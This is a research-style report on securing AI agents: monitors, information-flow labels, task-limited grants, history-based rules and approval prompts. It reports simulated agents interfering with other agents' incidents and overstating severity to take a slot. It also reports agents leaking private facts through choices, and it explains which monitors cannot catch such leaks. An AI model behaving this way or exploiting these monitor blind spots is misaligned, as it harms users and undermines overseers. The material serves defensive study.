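In the incident simulation, checks on single actions worked well when they had data on who owned each incident. Kanchi tested two such checks, a rule-based monitor and a smaller language model. Without them, agents interfered in 27 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 24 of 40 with DeepSeek, and the other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 and 14 runs, respectively. Both checks blocked all interference, and missed deadlines fell to at most one in 40 runs.

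An agent could also take the slot by overstating the severity of its own incident. Neither defence detected this, because agents are allowed to change their own incidents. It happened in a few of the defended runs, and in one of them the other agent missed its deadline. The monitor would have needed a reliable source for the incident's actual severity to catch it.

### When each run is acceptable

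A monitor could remember the whole run, know every relevant fact about the company and still miss one kind of failure. Suppose the scheduling assistant, which may not reveal why its user is busy, never mentions a reason and only offers a time:

| | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Why another slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
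| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both slots are free in both runs, so either offer is acceptable. But the runs differ only in the confidential reason, and the assistant offered a different slot in each. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could guess from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview. Run B alone doesn't reveal this problem, because the message contains no confidential words and the assistant might have chosen slot 11 for an innocent reason.

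Pandey and colleagues write the purpose rule, C₂, as a comparison. For a run t, low(t) is the task and other non-sensitive input, hi(t) is the sensitive context, and obs(t) is what the agent discloses. The function D keeps only the context that the purpose authorizes, which here is whether each slot is free. The function α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. A set of runs satisfies C₂ if, for every pair of runs t and t′ in it:

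low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⟹ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

If the task and everything the agent is entitled to use are the same in two runs, what the agent discloses must also be the same. Runs A and B break this rule.

Computer scientists knew long before AI agents that some rules can't be checked one run at a time. Schneider proved that a monitor that works by watching a single run and stopping it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that judge each run by itself and whose violations show up after a finite number of steps. A ban on information flowing from one variable to another isn't a safety property, because whether information flows depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent such flows enforce a stricter policy, which can also block runs that leak nothing.

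In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider develop a theory of rules about sets of runs, such as a limit on a system's average response time over all runs, which no slow run breaks by itself. A rule is *k-safety* if k runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. The purpose rule is 2-safety because two runs are enough. Clarkson and Schneider also show that a program can check a k-safety rule by treating k copies of the system as one larger system, which turns the rule into an ordinary safety property.

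### The impossibility theorem

Pandey and colleagues apply these ideas to agents and prove that if a monitor examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm for C₂, it detects no violations of C₂.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Consider any run t by itself. The only comparison is between t and itself, and α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t)), so the set {t} satisfies C₂.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag a run that satisfies the rule, so it can't flag t.
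3. This applies to every run. The monitor therefore flags nothing, including two runs that violate the rule together.

The proof does not depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions, so it also holds for monitors with a smarter model or more detailed labels.

The limit on monitors that see only one run holds even if flagging Run B counts as correct, which seems right if the assistant really does choose slots according to the confidential reason. In a second theorem, Pandey and colleagues take anything a monitor can observe in one run and construct two agents that could both have produced it, one that ignores the confidential reason and one that depends on it. The monitor has to make the same decision about both, so it either flags the agent that ignores the reason or misses the leak.

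The theorem applies only if the agent can choose what to disclose. If the company required the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor could check each offer against the calendar, and the offered slot could no longer reveal anything except the earliest free time.

### Three options for detection

The theorem leaves three ways to detect this kind of failure:

- Accept false alarms. A monitor could block every offer made after the assistant has read why slots are busy, but this would block most useful offers too.
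- Audit offline. A tester could give the assistant copies of the same calendar with different reasons in them and compare the offers.
- Compare runs during operation. The company's software could run the assistant again with the private details changed before it sends an offer.

Another possibility is to prevent the failure by letting the assistant write its offer from the free and busy times alone.

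Comparing runs is harder when the agent's choices are partly random. If the assistant picks between slots 10 and 11 with a fair coin toss, two runs will differ half the time even though it leaks nothing. An auditor then has to compare how often each slot appears over many runs, and no finite number of runs can show with certainty whether the assistant leaks information. Someone also has to define D and α, which can take considerable judgement for realistic tasks.

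Some defences against prompt injection already compare runs of an agent. *MELON* (2025) describes rerunning the agent with the user's task replaced by a neutral prompt. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, they probably came from instructions hidden in the data. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes replaying a step with the user's request present or masked, and with the tool's output original or cleaned. Neither test changes private information to see whether a disclosure depends on it, but both suggest that rerunning an agent is practical.

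Pandey and colleagues surveyed six other guardrails, including CaMeL and Fides, which track data as it moves through an agent. They placed each on the ladder according to its published design, without running any. Simple approval of each tool call covers none of the eight kinds of failure, CaMeL covers five, and Fides and a system called SAFEFLOW each cover seven. None of the six compares runs, so none covers the purpose failure. These counts are upper limits, since a bug could make a real guardrail perform worse than its design.

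They checked the ladder with a solver, a program that searches for examples satisfying a set of logical conditions. For each monitor and each kind of failure, the solver searched for the shortest failure that the monitor would miss. An exhaustive search gave the same result in all 72 cases. But the models they searched were small and artificial, so this doesn't show that the ladder describes a real company's systems well.

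### Judges that saw one run or two

Pandey and colleagues also gave the scheduling example to nine language models acting as judges. They used ten versions with different slots, reasons and wording, and ran each version three times. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and Kimi K2.6 blocked a step in three of its 30. Kimi also blocked a step in one of 30 harmless trials, so its three blocks probably reflect general caution. All nine models blocked an obviously unauthorized email in every trial.

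When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in only 17, so a model can miss the violation even when it sees both runs. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models would flag a harmless pair of runs, which a company would need to know before relying on them.

### Whether agents leak this way

The theorem shows what a monitor can't detect, but not whether agents actually fail in this way. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, and found no failures:

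| Test | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted instruction to forward a document | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Sharing within narrow limits | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| Choice of slot depending on a hidden reason | 0 of 80 | 3.7% |

The upper bound is the failure rate p at which n clean runs in a row would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Ten clean runs are weak evidence, because a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about 6% of the time.

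The first analysis of the scheduling test seemed to find a leak, but when the researchers read the raw output, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. An auditor who compares runs can easily find differences that don't matter to the policy.

Later models did leak in a different test. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents learn a private fact on one website and then complete a task on another. The user had told the agents not to share personal details. For example, an agent might learn that the user belonged to a trade union and then register the user for an event. It could complete the task either by registering through the union or by choosing "Continue without an organization".

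Agents based on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, picked the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the private fact was something else, they picked the same option in 1.2% of sessions. The websites were artificial and always included an option that matched the fact, which probably made leaks more likely than on most real sites. The scheduling test gave the model no obvious reason to prefer either slot, which may be why Sonnet 4.6 passed it.

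A monitor with access to the union membership could flag any choice that matched it. It would sometimes flag a coincidence, but probably rarely in these tests, given the 1.2% figure. The theorem rules out a single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm, but one that occasionally does could still be useful.

Agents can also reveal private facts in messages that never state them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) tested assistants on routine tasks, such as booking a hotel, with and without sensitive records in memory. A second model then tried to guess the sensitive fact from the replies alone. When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each named the fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But the second model's success rate was 16.2 to 25.2 percentage points higher when the assistants had the records than when they did not. A case counted as a success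 if the model guessed the fact within three tries from any of five replies, so the rate for a single message would be lower. In one example, an assistant booking a room for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. A filter that searches for the word "diabetes" would let that request through.

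## Ways to limit cross-domain paths

A filter that searches outgoing messages for forbidden words runs only when a message is about to be sent, and it has little information about the steps that led to the message. A company can act earlier by limiting what an agent may do in one task, tracking where the agent's data came from, or restricting later actions according to earlier ones. It can also split the work between agents or ask a person to approve each move from one domain to another. The owner of a domain can refuse agents access. All of these measures block some useful work along with the harmful paths.

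### Grants limited to a task

Many agents keep the same permissions for every task. A task-limited grant covers one task and expires when that task is done. Wei and Xiong propose writing the grant as a set of effects instead of a list of tools. An effect specifies an action, a resource and, where they matter, the recipients and the amount. For example, the grant would include "disclose the expense summary to Alice" instead of "may send mail", which only permits the use of a tool.

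Their authority test takes in the grant, the agent's plan and a record of what has already happened. C is again the set of granted effects, and κ(c) is the effect contract for call c, the signed list of everything that call could cause. The plan c₁, …, cₙ may go ahead only if four conditions hold:

1. The plan as a whole fits the grant: κ(c₁) ∪ … ∪ κ(cₙ) ⊆ C.
2. Each call still fits at the moment the agent makes it: κ(c) ⊆ C.
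3. The agent has met the grant's obligations, such as getting a manager's approval, and the labels on the data allow it to go where the plan sends it.
4. A shared ledger can reserve any money or quota that the call would use.

The second condition looks redundant, but agents revise their plans and vendors change their tools.

Checking the whole plan lets the software compare ways of doing the same job. In one of Wei and Xiong's examples, an assistant could summarise receipts on the user's device or send them to an outside analysis service. Using the service adds a disclosure that the grant doesn't include, so the software offers the local plan first. The ledger enforces limits that several agents share. Without it, two helper agents that each had permission to book one flight could book two, but the ledger would accept only the first reservation.

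For the manager's staffing update, the grant might allow the assistant to read the personnel folder and to disclose the project plan to the channel, but not to disclose personnel records there. The software would refuse the post if labels showed that the text drew on the note about medical leave. Without labels, the software couldn't detect where the text came from, so the test can't stop this leak by itself.

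Wei and Xiong prove that nothing the agent reads can add an effect to C, because grants arrive over a separate, signed channel. Planted text can still influence which of the granted effects the agent causes. If the user has authorized sending a summary to either Alice or Bob, a planted instruction can lead the agent to send it to Bob.

The guarantee depends on the contracts being accurate. If a translation tool started forwarding documents to a subcontractor and its operator didn't update the contract, every call would still pass the test without warning. A contract that is too broad can make the software block permitted actions. For example, if a mail service can certify only that a call may send something to somebody, the software has to refuse even a permitted message to Alice. Wei and Xiong would have each tool's operator, or an auditor the operator authorizes, sign a new contract for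 every version, which is a lot of work for a company that uses hundreds of tools.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes working software that uses a simpler kind of permission, which pairs a resource with an action. For example, a user can let an agent read calendar events on 15 October 2026 and nothing else. When the agent makes a call, the calendar application works out which permissions the call needs. The software subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none are left. If the agent may read only 15 October but makes a call that needs both 15 and 16 October, the software refuses the whole call. The same permissions can limit which parts of a web page a browser agent can use.

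AC4A controls which resources an agent can access, but not what the agent does with the text it reads. An assistant with permission to read the folder and post to the channel could still disclose the medical leave. But if human resources defined leave dates and reasons as separate resources, the manager could give the assistant access only to the dates, and the reason would never enter its context.

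AC4A also depends on each application correctly describing which resources a call touches. Even a correct description can let information through. Sharma and Grossman point out that an agent allowed to see only this week's events may learn about next week's from an event marked "weekly".

Few companies seem to have taken even the basic step of narrowing their agents' permissions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. Cequence, a security vendor, commissioned the survey.

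### Enforced information-flow labels

A label on the personnel note does nothing unless software outside the model enforces it. CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, were influential designs for enforcing such labels.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its planning model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. Its quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks those tags before each tool call. The staffing update would inherit the note's short list of readers, so a policy that compares this list with the channel's thirty members would stop the post.

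*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, with comparable task performance, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, which makes some tasks awkward. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance.

Microsoft's Fides is closer to an ordinary agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how it stores untrusted data in variables that the main model can pass to tools without reading. Suppose a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. A quarantined model reads the emails and gives a single yes-or-no answer, which is all the main model sees. If the answer is yes, the main model has the quarantined model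 put the details straight into a calendar entry. The emails can therefore influence the main model by only one bit, which a policy may allow.

Without label checks, an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o carried out 152 planted instructions. With them, it carried out none, and neither did Fides. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
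| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides recovers much of the task success lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allowed most of the tools. Many of the remaining failures occur because the policy is working as intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

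AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so the perfect security score is less impressive than it looks.

More recent systems show a wide range of costs:

| System and policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
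| Fides policy, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Rules on each action and the origin of its inputs, same paper | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| *SPA*, labels off | At most 0.4% | 53.0% |
| *SPA*, labels on | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |
| APPA, on two other benchmarks | 0 of 1,320 | 64.2% to 91% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the models and tests differ. But the two policies from *Formal Policy Enforcement* ran in the same software on AgentDojo, and the policy with more specific rules nearly doubled the number of completed tasks while letting through only slightly more attacks. In SPA, about 53% of trials with labels enabled stopped at a label check, usually because a plan fed untrusted output into a tool that required trusted input.

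*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to avoid such dead ends. When it blocks a call, it lists permitted ways forward, such as getting an approval, removing the sensitive part, or moving the risky reading into a separate branch. In tests on corporate tasks with one model, task completion fell from 88% to 35% without these suggestions.

Before it allows a call, APPA also calculates what the agent's label would be afterward. This matters when one tool both reads data from one domain and sends it to another. In one test, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A monitor that checked only what the agent had already read would allow that call.

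Another way to reduce the drawbacks of labelling is to stop labels from spreading to text that the labelled data didn't influence. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output. With one small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels at an episode miss rate of 3.9%, and a policy using its labels still blocked all 34 attack calls. A company would have to decide whether those misses are acceptable for a confidentiality rule.

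Someone also has to attach the labels. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a system for browser agents, and no attacks succeeded against it across five models, but the system relies on operators to label the elements of each page.

Newer models weaken the case for accepting these drawbacks, at least on the benchmarks. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because frontier models already resist its attacks without extra defences. But attackers can try instructions that aren't in a benchmark, and labels also catch honest mistakes such as the staffing update.

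### Rules that depend on history

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized the rule in finance and consulting that an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans shouldn't then see a competitor's. Nothing is off limits at the start. Access then depends on everything the analyst has read so far, so the same file may be open to one analyst and closed to another.

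Their model sorts data by the company it belongs to, and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. If a person or agent has already read the items in a set N, it may read a new item o only if, for every p in N:

class(o) ≠ class(p) or company(o) = company(p)

A second rule covers writing. It allows an agent to write to a company's file only if the agent hasn't read another company's confidential data. Suppose a consultancy's agent works for two competing oil companies and a bank:

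| Step | Request | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read Oil Company A's plans | Allow | The agent has read nothing yet |
| 2 | Read the bank's accounts | Allow | The bank is in a different conflict class |
| 3 | Read Oil Company B's plans | Refuse | B competes with A |
| 4 | Write a note in the bank's file | Refuse | The note could contain A's plans |

Step 4 shows why the rule for writing is necessary. A different agent might be allowed to read both the bank's file and Oil Company B's, and it could use the note to combine the two competitors' secrets without anyone breaking the reading rule.

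If the company had treated the personnel folder and the project channel as belonging to different parties, the writing rule would have blocked the manager's update. It would also have blocked a version saying only that the team would be one engineer short. The rule is so strict that once an agent has read two companies' confidential data, it can't write to either company's file.

The Chinese Wall model can let someone know either of two facts but not both, which Denning's lattice can't do. If a list of names and a list of salaries are in the same conflict class, an agent may read either one but then loses access to the other. However, somebody has to identify the dangerous combination in advance, and few people would have thought to list a restaurant charge and a recruiter's contact card.

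For agents, the company must also decide whose access history to track. If it tracks each session separately, an agent can read Oil Company A's plans in one session and B's in the next, perhaps with notes from the first still in its memory. If it tracks each agent separately, an employee can use two agents and combine their answers. Unlike a person, an agent can be given a clean history by deleting its context and memory, provided no memory or cache survives the deletion.

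APPA supports more general rules of this kind. A company can require that something has happened before a call, such as a manager's approval before a refund, or that something hasn't, such as an earlier payment of the same invoice. All of the agent's branches share one log, so starting a new branch doesn't erase the agent's history. The log records only what tools report, so the software may allow a second payment if the first succeeds but its confirmation never arrives. The cumulative-disclosure guard that Pandey and colleagues tested is also a history-based rule, but it keeps a running total instead of a list.

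### Dividing the work between agents

A company can also give the two halves of a path to different agents. In a post from October 2025, Meta proposed an "Agents Rule of Two" for deciding when to do this. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

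If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last property also covers actions such as restarting a server or deleting a file, so it is a better fit for the agent that reads support tickets.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe", although an agent with only those two properties can still do damage. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that any system that matters counts as sensitive under the rule, so such an agent should be able to change things only somewhere like a sandbox. Read this way, the rule depends heavily on what a company considers sensitive. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

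Like the trifecta test, the Rule of Two wouldn't have prevented the staffing leak, because the assistant needn't have read anything untrusted.

Splitting the work between agents helps with accidental leaks if the agents can exchange very little information. One agent could read the personnel folder and return only the number of engineers available each month, and another could write the update. APPA's branches work this way. Before a branch opens sensitive material, the software fixes the form of the branch's answer, which can't be free text. A whole number from 0 to 15 carries at most four bits, which isn't enough to describe an illness. The number could still reveal that someone will be away, so human resources would have to approve releasing it. A hijacked branch could also return a false number.

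If the agents can pass each other free text, the split may achieve little. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which a coordinating agent gives work to specialists. They first protected each agent separately with CaMeL. The coordinator correctly treated a database result as untrusted, but then included a summary of it in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request because it came from the coordinator, so text planted in the database could add a step to the messaging agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, and they prove that under mild assumptions any such team with an untrusted data source is vulnerable to it.

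One remedy splits each request into instructions, which go to the receiving agent's planning model, and data, which never reaches it. Software enforces the split by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

| Protection | Successful attacks, average of five models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

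Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. With no protection, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5% of them.

On a separate set of industrial tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest. CaMeL itself therefore accounts for most of the drop, which seems to shrink as models improve.

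These tests ran without any rules about who may receive which data. They show that planted text couldn't add steps to an agent's plan, but a team set up this way could still have posted the medical note if the manager's request led it to do so. A company could add rules about who may receive data, because the design can pass labels from one agent to the next.

### Approval at the crossing

Software can ask a person to approve only the tool calls that carry data into a domain with different rules. If a task has forty calls and only one of them does this, one prompt may be enough, whereas approving every call would take forty. The software has to recognise the crossing first, so this control usually depends on labels or a record of earlier steps.

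For the staffing update, a useful prompt would show the manager that the text includes a medical detail from the personnel folder and that thirty people, including two contractors, will be able to read it. It could also offer a version without the reason. Wei and Xiong similarly want prompts to show an action's consequence and a less intrusive alternative. The manager would probably notice the mistake. But human resources is responsible for the rule, so requests involving more serious disclosures should go to that department, even though this could delay the update by a day.

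An approval should also cover only what the person saw. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and expires with that call. If the agent changes the text or the recipient, it has to ask again.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, an agent designed to prompt the user less often. It takes the company's policies into account as it plans, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. When it can't avoid them, it can ask the user either to vouch for a piece of untrusted data, which may cover several later steps, or to approve a single call. For private data, the paper recommends approving single calls, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. SPIDES also needed fewer approvals than earlier defences with the same guarantees.

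There is good reason to want fewer prompts, since the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved many unsafe requests even when shown the full log. Wei and Xiong treat prompt fatigue as a security vulnerability and propose counting the approval requests a user sees per completed task.

Research on web browsers is more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Kravchenko and colleagues cite the study as evidence of approval fatigue, but it also shows that people heed some warnings. Rare prompts about specific consequences may well work better than constant ones about tool names, though none of these studies tested approval at crossings in a real company.

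Many companies now require human approval for fewer AI actions. Zorz reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access their data.

In a ten-market survey published by the security company Illumio (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*), 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. An agent with that power could open new paths for itself or for other agents.

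Illumio sells software that divides networks into isolated segments, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach. The respondents were also describing their own organisations, and the 70% figure doesn't measure how important the delegated decisions were, so some may have been trivial.

Another survey suggests that companies are becoming more careful. Among companies that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, VentureBeat). Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey. The drop doesn't contradict Illumio's figure, since a company can delegate more than it did last year and still have become more cautious over the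 summer.

### Refusal by the domain's owner

The owner of a domain can limit what outside agents do there without relying on controls in the agents themselves. JPMorgan Chase's policy of October 2026 allows outside agents some read-only access but doesn't let them make payments. A bank can apply such a rule without understanding the rest of the path, because it needs to know only whether the request comes from an agent and whether it would move money.

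A bank that refuses payments made through outside agents blocks every path that ends in such a payment, whether the cause is a planted instruction or a mistake. This does not block paths that carry information out of the bank, such as the one that leaked a balance in Croce and South's demonstration.

Human resources could likewise close the personnel folder to all agents. Then the staffing leak couldn't happen in the same way, but the manager would have to read the files and write the update without an agent's help. Some managers might paste the note into the assistant instead. Customers can also get around a refusal by giving an agent their password.

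JPMorgan has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a security one. An outside agent that could move money might shift savings to whichever bank paid the most interest, and customers might stop opening JPMorgan's own app. The bank also earns money from controlling access. CNBC reported in November 2025 that it had secured payment from the companies that connect most outside apps to its customers' accounts. These interests don't make the security argument wrong, since a mistaken payment can be hard to recover, but an owner that profits from keeping agents out may refuse more access than security requires.

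### What NIST and OWASP ask for

NIST doesn't yet have a finished standard for what agents may do. Its concept paper on agent identity treats identification, authorization, delegation and logging as open problems, as Wei and Xiong note. NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53, already covers much of this. It includes controls for separation of duties, least privilege (AC-6) and the flow of information within and between systems (AC-4). An organisation that follows the catalogue can apply these controls to agents now, but it has to work out the details itself.

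In the "Excessive Agency" entry of its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, the software security nonprofit OWASP recommends giving a model few tools, each with narrow functions and permissions. It also recommends that tools act with the user's own permissions and that a person approve high-impact actions. The systems that receive requests, rather than the model, should decide what to allow. OWASP's later list of risks for agents includes the abuse of identity and privileges and insecure communication between agents.

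This is sensible advice, but it mostly concerns single tools and single actions. The office assistant could have followed nearly all of it, because it used the manager's own permissions and nobody would have classed a staffing update as high-impact. The controls that follow data or history from one step to the next address more of the problem:

| Control | Private data leaving its domain | Untrusted text directing an action | Harmless facts combined | One party performing separate duties |
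| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-limited grants | Blocks recipients outside the grant, if labels are accurate | Confines the action to granted effects | Only by withholding a source | Only if no grant covers both duties |
| Information-flow labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| History-based rules | Yes, but also blocks harmless messages | Yes, but also blocks harmless actions | Yes, for combinations listed in advance | Yes, if the history covers the whole task |
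| Divided work | Limits leaks to what the interface can carry | Yes, if instructions and data stay separate | Yes, if no agent receives all the facts | Only if the agents are independent |
| Approval at the crossing | If the approver notices | If the approver notices | Rarely, because each fact looks harmless | Yes, if the approver is independent |
| Refusal by the owner | Yes, if it covers reading | Yes, if it covers actions | Yes, if it covers one of the sources | Yes, if it covers one of the duties |
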